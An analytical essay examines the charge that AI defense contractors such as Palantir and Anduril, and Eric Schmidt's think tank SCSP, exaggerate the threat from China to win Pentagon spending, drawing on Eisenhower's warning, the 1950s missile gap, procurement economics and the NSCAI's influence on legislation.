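# Defense-Technology Firms, the China Threat and the Charge of an "AI-Industrial Complex"

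## The military-industrial complex argument and its use against AI contractors

The term "military-industrial complex" refers to a country's armed forces and the industry that supplies them, seen as a group whose shared interests shape public policy. President Dwight Eisenhower made the phrase famous in 1961. Since about 2024, critics of US defense policy have applied it to the companies that sell artificial intelligence to the Pentagon. The critics say these companies and their allies exaggerate the threat from China to win military spending on AI. Some call the alliance of AI companies, their investors and the national security state an "AI-industrial complex".

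Palantir, which the investor Peter Thiel co-founded, sells software that pools and analyzes data for the armed forces and other agencies. Anduril, which Palmer Luckey founded in 2017 with early money from Thiel's investment firm, makes drones, sensor towers and other autonomous systems. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a think tank that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded in October 2021 after chairing a national commission on AI and security. Palantir and Anduril have increased their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors, according to the Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI*. They started from a low base, however, and in 2024 most of the Pentagon's money for contractors still went to the five "primes": Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Boeing.

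### Eisenhower's warning

Eisenhower, a former general, gave his farewell address on television on January 17, 1961, three days before he left office. He said that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War but now had a permanent one. Three and a half million people worked in the defense establishment, and the country spent more on military security each year than all its corporations earned in net income. He asked the government to guard against the "unwarranted influence" of the military-industrial complex, "whether sought or unsought". That wording includes influence that an industry gains through its size alone, without any conspiracy.

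Eisenhower thought the arms were necessary. "We recognize the imperative need for this development", he said in the same passage as his warning about the military-industrial complex, as transcribed in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*. He also described the communist adversary as ruthless and likely to remain a danger indefinitely. In his account, a real enemy existed alongside an arms lobby that was too powerful. A critic who cites him to show that a threat is false is attributing to him an argument he never made.

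In a less quoted passage, Eisenhower said that research had become expensive and that the federal government was paying for a growing share of it. He feared that federal money would come to dominate the nation's scholars and, conversely, that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". The second fear fits the AI case fairly well, because officials who buy an unfamiliar technology depend on its makers to explain what it can do. The Brennan Center raises a modern version of this concern, that industry leaders are taking a larger part in policy on how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees technologies in which they have a financial stake.

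Eisenhower's private papers suggest that he meant his warning about the military-industrial complex. Teaching American History's *Eisenhower and the Origins of the "Military-Industrial Complex"* describes diaries and letters in which he called military spending "sterile" and worried that it would crowd out schools and infrastructure. But the editor who introduces his *Farewell Address (1961)* for the same site points out that his administration's nuclear weapons policy had nurtured the complex.

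Later writers turned Eisenhower's warning into a theory. He had spoken of a potential danger, but by the mid-1960s student activists and opponents of the Vietnam War were saying it was already real. They drew on the sociologist C. Wright Mills as much as on Eisenhower. Mills's 1956 book *The Power Elite* had described a ruling group of military and corporate chiefs. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith admitted that he and others quoted Eisenhower because a conservative general gave them "flank protection".

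In the mature theory, contractors want orders, the armed services want weapons, and members of Congress want jobs in their districts. Each can give the others what they want, an arrangement political scientists call an iron triangle. The economists J. Paul Dunne and Elisabeth Sköns added an account of how costs rise. Firms understate a weapon's cost or risk to win the contract, the military then asks for improvements, and each improvement leads to a renegotiation of the price, generally in the contractor's favor. Dunne and Sköns concede that writers use the term "military-industrial complex" loosely and that it has no consistent theoretical foundation. All of this could happen even if everyone described the enemy accurately, so the claim that the complex also distorts how the enemy is described needs its own evidence.

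### Threat inflation and the missile gap

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. The definition does not depend on motive, so a person can inflate a threat they sincerely believe in. The classic example is the "missile gap", a controversy that was still going on when Eisenhower gave his address.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets were building ICBMs sooner and in larger numbers than their own country was. In 1959 the secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many ICBMs as the United States.

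Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA volume on the episode, include an essay by two of the agency's analysts that compares the forecasts with what the Soviets had. The US intelligence agencies agreed on these forecasts in February 1960, with the Air Force dissenting on the later years:

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force forecast | Intelligence agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
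| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The United States was ahead by then and had probably been ahead since 1959.

The Air Force and opposition politicians gained from the error. A bigger Soviet threat would help the Air Force compete with the Army and Navy for money, and Bird and Bird find that the Air Force made the worst exaggerations. In the next major estimate, it expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Senators Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy backed Air Force generals who challenged Eisenhower's defense policy, and Kennedy won the presidency in 1960.

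Self-interest explains much of the spread between the estimates of 50 and 200. It doesn't explain as well why the Army and Navy, which had every reason to keep the number down, were also wrong by a factor of twelve. American analysts could see little of the Soviet program. The Soviet Union was closed to most foreign travel, the CIA had no well-placed source in the missile program for most of the 1950s, and Eisenhower stopped flights of the U-2 spy plane for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing when he said in February 1959 that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs, but the Soviets were in fact testing their first ICBM. Analysts reasonably took the continued tests as a sign that the Soviets meant to deploy it widely, and did not know that Moscow had decided against this. British analysts, who worked from much the same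 raw intelligence, came closer on the ICBMs but did poorly on shorter-range missiles, which suggests that assumptions mattered as well as budgets.

Industry played a smaller part than the story's reputation suggests, and some of its advice pointed to a less urgent Soviet threat. In August 1959 a panel that included men from Hughes Aircraft, Sylvania and other contractors told the CIA that the Soviet missile program was moving at a "deliberate" pace, a sharp change from the earlier belief in a crash program. Contractors also explained to CIA analysts what building a large missile force involves. The analysts used this to estimate that a big Soviet program would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but they found no trace of them.

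By September 1961, satellite photographs and a Soviet colonel who spied for the West had shown that the forecast was false. An official estimate published by the State Department confirms that the Soviets deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers at a single complex. But the same estimate put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, more than the false forecast had given for mid-1961. The threat the Air Force described did arrive in some form, about three years late and after the United States had built a larger force.

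### Four claims in one charge

The charge against today's defense-technology firms runs together four claims:

- The firms profit from military spending on AI.
- The firms, and allied bodies such as SCSP, present China as an urgent danger.
- Their message changes laws and budgets.
- The danger is overstated.

Profit is the easiest element to show. A critic can use contract records and company accounts for a firm, and the investments of the founder and donors for a think tank. The message is also mostly on the public record. In October 2024, for instance, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, published an essay, *The Defense Reformation*. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Sankar wrote that the country was in a "state of undeclared emergency" and used the threat from China to argue that the Pentagon must adopt new technology quickly. To establish a pattern,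 a critic would need to show that such statements are typical of the firms and go beyond what officials were already saying.

Influence is harder to show, because Congress may have wanted what a company asked for anyway. Good evidence would be a company's proposal that passed into law nearly word for word, or a budget line that the military had not requested. Officials also have their own reasons for worrying about China. When Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a plan in August 2023 to field large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, she named the Chinese military as the reason, then went to Silicon Valley to seek suppliers.

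Whether the danger is overstated depends on China's forces, its intentions, and what its AI can do in a war. Palantir's revenue is not evidence about any of these. A roofer gains by telling a homeowner that the roof leaks, but the roofer may still be right. The roofer's interest is a reason to get a second opinion, preferably from someone who will not be bidding for the job. A careful reader who applied that rule in 1960 would rightly have discounted the Air Force's estimate of Soviet missiles, but could not have used it to work out that the actual number was four.

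Someone can also accept the most alarming view of China and still argue that companies with a stake in how the threat is judged should not help write the rules for buying weapons. Eisenhower took roughly this position on the Soviet Union.

### How the critique reached AI companies

Two versions of the argument appeared within a week of each other in April 2024. In *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, the anthropologist Roberto González (2024) argued that the complex was spreading from the Washington area to Silicon Valley. He accepted that much of the Pentagon's budget still pays for conventional weapons. But he saw large technology companies, venture capital and private equity firms, and startups that favor speed over caution now benefiting too, and he expected the result to be costly.

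Michael Klare (2024), in *Meet the New Military-Industrial Complex*, reported from an Army exercise in California where American and allied forces practiced repelling a "near-peer adversary" from Pacific islands. He predicted that the alliance between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley would put more pressure on Congress to raise military spending and would deepen the focus on war with China. This prediction comes close to the full charge, but it is a forecast. Much of what Klare saw also points to demand from the military, since senior officers told him that the Pentagon's own laboratories and traditional contractors could not supply the technology.

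Michael Brenes and William Hartung developed the argument about money furthest in *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* (2024), published by the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained US foreign policy. They see venture capital as the new element. It comes from funds that buy stakes in many young companies, hoping that a few will grow enormously. Under the cost-plus contracts common among prime contractors, the government repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee. A venture-backed firm often spends its investors' money first and seeks a large contract afterwards, so the investors are betting on a future military market, sometimes years before the firm has anything to sell.

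That gives investors a reason to promote the market. Brenes and Hartung cite a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article in which two partners at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has invested in Anduril, urged their peers to "bet on America", largely meaning American arms companies. Phenomenal World (2026) adds that competition among the major powers over autonomous weapons attracts speculative finance, and that governments have changed how they buy weapons to accommodate venture-funded companies. Nobody seems to know how much money is involved. Brenes and Hartung found press estimates ranging from $6 billion a year for military and aerospace startups to $125 billion over four years, a gap they blame on a lack of disclosure.

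Brenes and Hartung present Rebellion Defense as a warning. Two years after its founding, this AI startup had Schmidt's backing, $150 million in venture capital and a valuation of $1 billion. It hired lobbyists and former Pentagon employees, as older contractors do. In 2023 it failed to win the contract on which its chief executive had staked the company, and he resigned. Investors, not taxpayers, bore the losses, which is a point in favor of the venture model, as Brenes and Hartung partly concede. They respond that the government might bail out such a firm once it held large contracts. They may be right, but Rebellion's failure isn't evidence of this because it never reached that stage.

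Brenes and Hartung's account of influence is stronger. Retired officers who join venture capital firms do not count as lobbyists under current law, so they escape the limits on lobbying their former offices. The startups and the primes are also rivals, and Brenes and Hartung expect Congress to settle the contest by funding both, because the older weapons programs support jobs in too many districts to be cut. One of their examples is Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who resigned in 2024 and joined Palantir while calling for a rapid military buildup against China. But Gallagher had led the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party before he took the job. Brenes and Hartung themselves say that his economic and ideological incentives coincide, so it is very hard to tell which of them motivates him.

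The Quincy brief's criticism of exaggeration is mainly about weapons. Brenes and Hartung argue that the Pentagon has oversold new technology since at least the "electronic battlefield" of the Vietnam War, a network of sensors that the Viet Cong defeated with decoys and other simple countermeasures. They do not check the companies' claims about China's forces against the forces themselves. A reader could therefore accept everything the brief says about miracle weapons and still agree with Palantir about how dangerous China is.

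Other writers have applied the phrase to different targets. In *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, Kevin Frazier (2024) worried about the leading AI laboratories, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That autumn, the White House had issued a memorandum telling agencies to adopt the most advanced models. Few companies could build them, so Frazier expected the government to become dependent on a handful of suppliers. President Joe Biden then brought the idea to its largest audience in his farewell address on January 15, 2025, when he recalled Eisenhower and warned of a "tech-industrial complex" that could endanger the country. In *Biden uses farewell address to warn an ultra-wealthy 'oligarchy'*, Miller, Megerian and Long (2025) reported that he was concerned about the concentration of wealth and power among a very few people and the retreat of social media companies from fact-checking.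 Biden's phrase covers weapons suppliers, but they were not his main subject.

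## What Palantir and Anduril say about China, and what critics reply

In essays, books and statements to Congress, Palantir and Anduril argue that China is arming fast and that American deterrence is failing. Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing opponents that it would fail or do them more harm than good. The companies blame the way the Pentagon buys weapons, and they propose software and cheap autonomous weapons as the solution. Their best-known critics mostly accept that the Pentagon buys badly, but they dispute the companies' explanation for this and whether the companies can fix the problem.

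### From Chinese factories to cheap drones

Shyam Sankar made Palantir's case in his 2024 essay *The Defense Reformation*, which he attached to his *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2025). Sankar calls China a peer and dismisses the usual term, "near-peer", as a euphemism. His main evidence is that China is now the best at mass production, as the United States was in the Second World War. He told the senators that Xi Jinping had ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan before the end of the decade. Anduril's chief strategy officer made a similar case to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in the *Opening Statement of Christian Brose* (2024). Brose cited an estimate that China has more than 200 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. He said China had designed its buildup to wear down the small number of costly ships and aircraft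 on which American power depends.

Sankar also thinks Chinese arms makers are strong because they sell mostly to civilians. At a Hudson Institute event, he said that they earn only 27 percent of their revenue from the PLA and that the rest comes from Americans buying cheap goods on Amazon. He wants American contractors to have commercial businesses too, as Palantir does.

Sankar writes that the West has "empirically lost" deterrence. He lists Russia's annexation of Crimea and its war in Ukraine, Iranian attacks on American bases, and the October 2023 massacre in Israel. His examples for China are the militarization of the Spratly Islands and the tempo of operations around Taiwan. These two examples are weak evidence that deterrence of China has failed, because China had not invaded Taiwan when he wrote.

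Brose's version of the argument is easier to check. He said that years of war games, some run by the committee he was addressing, suggest that the United States would run out of critical munitions in less than a week of war with China. Replacing them would take years. The Pentagon planned to buy only 118 of its long-range anti-ship missiles for fiscal year 2024. Both men conclude that the ability to keep producing weapons is what deters an enemy, and Sankar even calls stockpiles "irrelevant".

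Sankar traces the failure to the "Last Supper", a dinner the Pentagon held in 1993 for the heads of its leading contractors. After the meal, William Perry, the deputy defense secretary, told them to expect deep and lasting cuts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes his later recollection that he wanted them to plan for "a new low plateau". A wave of mergers followed. Sankar counts 51 prime contractors before the dinner and five today.

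Sankar regrets the rise of defense specialists more than the loss of competition. Before the Berlin Wall fell, he writes, only 6 percent of defense spending went to companies that specialized in defense. Chrysler made missiles as well as cars, and the cereal company General Mills made artillery. The specialists' share is now 86 percent, although the chart behind these figures covers only major weapon systems, not all defense spending. He says the specialists have come to resemble their only customer, the Pentagon, which he calls a monopsony, the single buyer in a market.

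Anduril's account starts thirty years earlier. Its 2022 manifesto, *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, blames Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who introduced a new planning and budgeting system in the early 1960s. According to the extract in Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document*, McNamara did not believe that the Soviet Union could out-innovate the United States, so he put predictability first. Brose adds that after the Cold War, planners did not expect to lose many weapons in combat and bought a few "exquisite" ones. Contractors liked these weapons because rivals could not easily copy them. The two companies' accounts can both be true, but if McNamara's rules caused most of the damage, the 1993 dinner matters much less than Sankar says.

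Sankar's remedy is software, which he calls "the most important and malleable weapon system". In Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change* (2024), he also proposes using AI to make the department more efficient. Brose wants thousands of uncrewed vessels and tens of thousands of autonomous aircraft and spacecraft, which ordinary factories could help build. Anduril casts the fuel tank for one Air Force test vehicle by a process used for large toys, and presses airframe parts much as manufacturers press fiberglass bathtubs.

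The companies' self-interest is clearest in the solutions they propose, because each recommends what it sells. Someone could agree with everything they say about China and about Pentagon purchasing and still prefer a different solution, such as government shipyards.

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, writes more for engineers than for officials. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska complain that a generation of founders talked of lofty purposes and then built photo-sharing apps. They want that talent to work on national problems, including defense. William Hartung does not dispute the call for a common purpose, but in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy—They're Bloodthirsty* (2025) he objects to making that purpose "a supposedly more efficient way to build killing machines". They disagree about values, so better intelligence on China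 would not settle the matter.

Sankar's language has become more alarming. In his 2024 essay he wrote of "a hot Cold War II". In 2026 he and a co-author expanded the essay into a book, *Mobilize*, whose subtitle includes the words "Stop World War III". In a passage that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes, they wonder whether that war "had already started" and write that investors, founders and the Pentagon are now ready for reform. So Sankar's alarm grew while the obstacles he had complained about were shrinking. He might have written this way to help sales, or because he thought China was moving faster than the reforms.

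### What the companies ask for

Critics say the companies describe China as they do to win military spending. But most of the companies' requests are to change rules or move existing money. Anduril's chief executive gave Congress a short list of requests in the *Statement of Brian Schimpf* (2023). The table combines them with those in Sankar's essay, Brose's testimony and the 2022 manifesto.

| Type of request | Palantir | Anduril |
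|---|---|---|
| More money | Overlapping programs that compete with each other; Sankar calls the duplication insurance | "Orders of magnitude more weapons"; government investment in later factories |
| Moving money | A share of the budget, even 5 percent, for the commands that fight wars; power to shift funds in two months instead of two years | Large production contracts for newer firms; prime contracts for software companies |
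| Changing rules | No cost-plus contracts for 95 percent of purchases; no repayment of contractors' own research; commercial products first | Contests between working products instead of written proposals; frequent new competitions for large programs; more data rights for vendors on small programs |

Neither company names a figure for the total defense budget in these texts, and Schimpf rejected "unconstrained resource allocations". Palmer Luckey went further and told CNBC, according to The Nation (2026), that the United States could have a more effective defense for perhaps half of its $1 trillion budget if it stopped buying the "wrong things".

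Luckey's remark is hard to reconcile with Brose's testimony. Buying ten times as many weapons with half the money would require the average weapon to cost a twentieth as much. Brose also said that the country still needs expensive weapons and that the cheap ones should supplement them, so there is less to cut. Luckey's remark is good evidence that he is willing to argue for lower total spending, even though it isn't a budget plan.

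A change in procurement rules can help a company as much as a larger defense budget. If the Pentagon had to buy commercial products first, for example, Palantir would benefit because it already sells them.

### Cost-plus contracts and private capital

The companies' strongest defense is that they oppose cost-plus contracts, which made the old military-industrial complex so expensive. A company that develops a product with its own money has different incentives from one working under such a contract.

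Suppose a traditional contractor signs a cost-plus contract to build 1,000 drones for the Pentagon, with an expected cost of $100 million and a fixed fee of $10 million. If the work costs $150 million, the government pays $160 million and the contractor still earns $10 million. It earns the same fee if it finds a way to do the work for $80 million. Saving money could even reduce its fee on the next contract. If that fee is set at 10 percent of expected costs, based on its past costs, the contractor would get $8 million after spending $80 million, but $15 million after spending $150 million.

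A venture-funded rival spends $40 million of its investors' money to develop a drone, which it then sells at a fixed price of $100,000. Each drone costs $50,000 to build, so selling 1,000 of them earns the company $50 million before development costs and $10 million after. If it finds a way to build the drones for less, it keeps the savings. If the drone doesn't work and nobody buys it, the investors bear the $40 million loss instead of taxpayers.

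Sankar cites SpaceX, which he says developed a rocket for $400 million when NASA had estimated $4 billion. He accepts that cost-plus contracts may be the right way to buy an aircraft carrier. Anduril's founders wanted from the start to develop products in-house and sell them off the shelf, according to Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*. The company said it would pay for its first large "Arsenal" factory from a $1.5 billion private funding round, according to TWZ's *"Hyperscale" Weapons Factory Vision Outlined By Anduril*.

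Not all of the money at risk has been private, though. Brose told Congress in December 2024 that Anduril was "spending our own money", and cited a rocket-motor plant in Mississippi as one example. That same month Anduril received its first funding for rocket motors under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government pay to expand domestic industry. ASDNews' *Anduril Expands Rocket Motor Production* (2026) describes a further award for the Mississippi plant. Palantir got about $2 million in its early days from In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment arm.

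The drone example also shows why critics are suspicious. If the Pentagon orders only 200 drones, the venture-funded company loses $30 million. It needs to sell 800 to break even, and 8,000 to return ten times its investors' money from sales. Traditional contractors like large orders too, but they risk much less when an order is small.

Venture investors do look for returns on that scale. The political theorist Elke Schwarz explains in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025) that about 6 percent of venture deals produce 60 percent of the returns. A successful company may therefore have to return 50 or 100 times the original investment to make up for the failures. Palantir's investors also have high expectations. In November 2025 its market value was more than 100 times its annual revenue, according to Aboulafia's *April 2026 Letter*.

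Critics conclude that these companies need the threat to last. In *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* (2026), Schwarz argues that businesses whose returns depend on war and conflict have to keep fostering the conditions that produce them. The historian Susannah Glickman gives an example in *The War Over Defense Tech* (2025), an essay for the New York Review of Books. In 2023 a representative of America's Frontier Fund, a venture firm backed by Peter Thiel and Eric Schmidt, told investors that if "the China/Taiwan situation happens", the fund's investments would go up ten times "overnight". The remark shows that the fund expected to profit from a war, not that it wanted one, and the speaker did not represent Palantir or Anduril.

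The critics' conclusion is somewhat too strong. A company can win orders by taking business from the prime contractors. As Luckey's remark implies, Anduril could grow many times over while the total budget shrank. Palantir also has private customers. Still, if China looked less dangerous, Congress would be less willing to take money from established programs, so both companies would probably lose something.

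### Schwarz on hype

Schwarz also explains why a venture-funded arms company might exaggerate even if its founders were sincere. A startup typically has to show progress every 18 to 24 months to raise more money, but the Pentagon often takes longer than that to buy anything. The company overpromises to keep investors' confidence in the meantime. The investors usually hope to sell their stakes within 10 to 12 years. The price depends on what buyers expect of the company, and those who expect a long rivalry with China will pay more.

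She thinks enthusiasm for the technology then turns into enthusiasm for war. One of her examples is Palantir's slogan "The Primacy of Winning", which could refer to beating an enemy or a competitor. She attributes the change in mood mainly to a handful of linked American firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Thiel's Founders Fund, and does not blame all investors equally.

Schwarz's mechanism better explains why companies exaggerate their products than why they would exaggerate an enemy. Food-delivery startups also overpromise, without a foreign threat to point to. She attributes record defense spending to instability in Europe and geopolitical tension, and she recognizes that Ukrainians need a continued supply of weapons to survive, so some of the demand doesn't depend on hype. To show that the companies inflate the threat from China, she would have to compare their statements with independent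 estimates of Chinese forces, which she does not do in the 2026 essay.

### Glickman on history and lock-in

Glickman also disputes the companies' view of the past. Sankar has said that founders such as Jack Northrop and Howard Hughes won the Second World War and the early Cold War. Glickman credits government planning, citing the historian Otis Graham's finding that a single public body, the Defense Plant Corporation, built about 30 percent of the plant capacity used in American mobilization. In the 1980s corporate raiders weakened Lockheed and Martin Marietta with debt. After the Last Supper the two merged, and the new company closed a quarter of its plants and laid off 100,000 workers. Glickman expects venture-funded firms to repeat the pattern because she thinks they are better at raising their own value than at making durable products.

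Like her, Sankar complains that the prime contractors care more about dividends and share buybacks than about engineering. He may be right about cost-plus contracts even if he is wrong about the 1940s.

Glickman's point about lock-in is harder for the companies to answer. Palantir's code is closed, and an organization that builds its data systems on the software will find it expensive to leave. She quotes Eric Robinson, a former Army officer who used the software in the 2010s, as saying that Palantir would recode a customer's data "so you couldn't export it again". In the drone example, the fixed price protects taxpayers only if the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Without a rival, the company could cut its production cost to $30,000 and keep charging $100,000.

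Sankar replies that the government can write the protections it needs into its contracts, and that only the older contractors have tried to own the government's data. Anduril gives a better answer by proposing open technical standards and frequent new competitions for large programs. Georgetown Law's *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* supports the general idea, arguing that competition for the first contract is not enough unless the government keeps credible alternatives for as long as it uses the system. But Anduril also wants vendors to keep more data rights on small programs, which can grow, and it has little to lose from new competitions until it holds the large programs itself.

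### Mullins on deregulation

Margaret Mullins advised the deputy secretary of defense from 2023 to 2025. In her *Foreign Affairs* essay, *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* (2026), she agrees that the country cannot produce critical military supplies fast enough in a crisis, but she disagrees about the cause. Between 1982 and 1987, well before the Last Supper, the number of suppliers in defense subsectors fell by 67 percent. Chrysler, Ford and IBM had largely left the business by 1990. If she is right, the dinner sped up a decline that globalization, financial pressure and falling budgets had already caused.

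Mullins also argues that Washington has already tried what the companies recommend. Laws passed in 1994 and 1996 cut military-specific rules and told the Pentagon to prefer commercial products, but the results were disappointing. Sankar replies that the Pentagon never properly obeyed, and he calls the preference for commercial products "the most violated law in the land". Palantir did have to sue the Army under the 1994 law before it won a major contract.

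The 1990s are a poor test of looser purchasing rules because the Pentagon's purchasing workforce also shrank by half between 1989 and 1999, leaving fewer people to manage more complicated contracts. It is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the rules and how much from the staff cuts. Mullins wants the Pentagon to hire more buyers and engineers, which would help whichever caused more of the harm. The companies could accept that without giving up their main demands.

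Mullins points out that when the Pentagon used fixed-price contracts to shift the risk of innovation onto suppliers, costs rose and schedules slipped. Anduril can reply that it means to sell products it has already developed, so the riskiest work is over before the government signs a contract. Mullins doubts that investors will keep paying for that work. She expects them to avoid long, uncertain research that only the military needs and to favor products with civilian buyers, as Palantir did. Schimpf concedes part of this when he says that there will never be a true marketplace for aircraft carriers.

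Mullins's strongest argument is about mergers. Anduril has bought nine companies since 2017, and Palantir has bought seven since 2013. Buying small startups reduces competition much less than merging Lockheed with Martin Marietta did. But the companies say they need the purchases to expand what they can offer, and Mullins notes that the older contractors gave the same reason in the 1980s and 1990s.

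Mullins also warns that software alone will not produce ships and munitions. Anduril's plant in Mississippi partly addresses this concern, since it made the company the third American supplier of solid rocket motors. Public money is helping to pay for the plant, which is the kind of support Mullins recommends.

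## How the China argument reaches laws, budgets and contracts

The best-documented route from warnings about China to American law is a public commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created it in 2018, and Eric Schmidt chaired it until it closed in October 2021. His think tank, SCSP, then took on many of its staff and kept its focus on China.

### What NSCAI asked for and what it got

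Congress told the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security, according to the preface of the commission's *Final Report* (2021). Congress also asked about ethics and the risks of military use, but it had already decided that the country needed more AI. The 15 commissioners included executives from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell computing services to the government. VentureBeat reported that the Google and Microsoft commissioners abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest.

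In the executive summary of the *Final Report*, the commissioners wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to lead the world in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". They thought the US armed forces could lose their technical advantage in the same period if they didn't adopt AI faster. The commissioners also said the United States was still ahead in critical areas.

*AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson, 2021) reported that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, wanted the Pentagon's AI research budget to rise from about $1.5 billion a year to $8 billion by 2025. The commission also wanted funding for civilian AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. Schmidt and his vice chair, Robert Work, wrote that they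 expected "hundreds of billions" in federal spending in the coming years. Federal Budget IQ (2021) put the multi-year requests at more than $170 billion and called them aspirational because Congress had little room in its budget.

NSCAI made it easy for Congress to act by sending recommendations from 2019 on, before its final report, and by supplying draft legislation. Congress put many of the recommendations into the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most of the federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed as part of that bill.

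Sources disagree on how many of NSCAI's recommendations became law. NSCAI counted more than 19 in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, according to ExecutiveGov (2021). The Brennan Center says Congress wrote more than 100 into law in 2021, with bipartisan support. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) gives "over 190 laws", which can't be a count of statutes because Congress passed fewer than 100 that year. Counting recommendations also gives a new study the same weight as a billion-dollar program.

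The defense money fell well short of what NSCAI wanted. For fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI and $1.4 billion for a network to connect its forces, according to the Brennan Center. Together, these requests equal 40 percent of NSCAI's $8 billion target, although the categories don't match exactly. The Pentagon then requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, but that sum includes the drones as well as the AI inside them.

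### SCSP and the CHIPS Act

SCSP was set up to recommend ways to strengthen America's "long-term global competitiveness" as AI changes security, the economy and society, according to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). Work and Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, joined the board, and NSCAI's executive director became the chief executive. SCSP is a program of a foundation that Schmidt and his wife control, so its main backer is one investor rather than a group of contractors.

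SCSP also runs the AI+ Expo, an annual event in Washington. A reporter for Fortune (2025) who attended wrote that it promoted Schmidt's view of AI, business, geopolitics and defense as interconnected. The reporter also found government agencies eager to use the exhibitors' models, so some demand already existed.

Schmidt's influence on a spending law is clearest in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which included $52 billion for the American chip industry. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* traces his part in it. In 2019, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said he had "received input" from Schmidt on a $100 billion technology plan that later became part of the legislation. After the Senate passed a version in 2021, Schmidt said NSCAI had "played a big role". His family foundation owned shares in several chipmakers.

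Schmidt may have overstated his role. By March 2021, according to Peterson, Congress had already authorized chip programs in another law, and President Biden had voiced support for tens of billions of dollars in aid. Schmidt probably helped the bill, but it had other powerful backers.

### Schmidt's investments

*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) lists Schmidt's early investment in Rebellion Defense among his many AI interests. Winters worked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which sued NSCAI for its records. NSCAI said it was committed to transparency and pointed to its public meetings and the thousands of pages it had released, but Winters writes that the commission opened its meetings and records only after a court ordered it to. The government still withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's financial disclosure.

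Schmidt's spokesperson told the Tech Transparency Project that he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements". In May 2023, before testifying to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Schmidt filed a *Witness Disclosure Requirement* form that named Rebellion Defense among the companies he served as a director, officer or adviser. He may well have followed every rule, but people outside government can't use a disclosure they can't read to decide how much to discount his advice.

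Schmidt also had financial ties to China. In 2019 his foundation put nearly $17 million into a feeder fund for Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. That September an aide asked NSCAI employees to suggest people Schmidt could meet in China "in a personal capacity", and one of them agreed to help. Tech Transparency Project says this may have broken ethics rules on the use of government staff, although the emails it obtained do not show whom the employees recommended. SCSP declined to comment.

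The Hillhouse investment complicates the charge that Schmidt warned about China for profit. A collapse in US-China relations would probably have hurt the fund, which gave him a reason to play the threat down. On the same trip, according to a Chinese university's summary, he told a former Chinese deputy foreign minister that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy.

Schmidt's stake in weapons has since become more direct. He formed Perennial Autonomy, a California company that makes drones and drone interceptors (DRONELIFE, 2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon gave it a three-year contract worth up to $500 million. That September, it was one of the two top scorers in a Pentagon drone competition (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*). The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils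 top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

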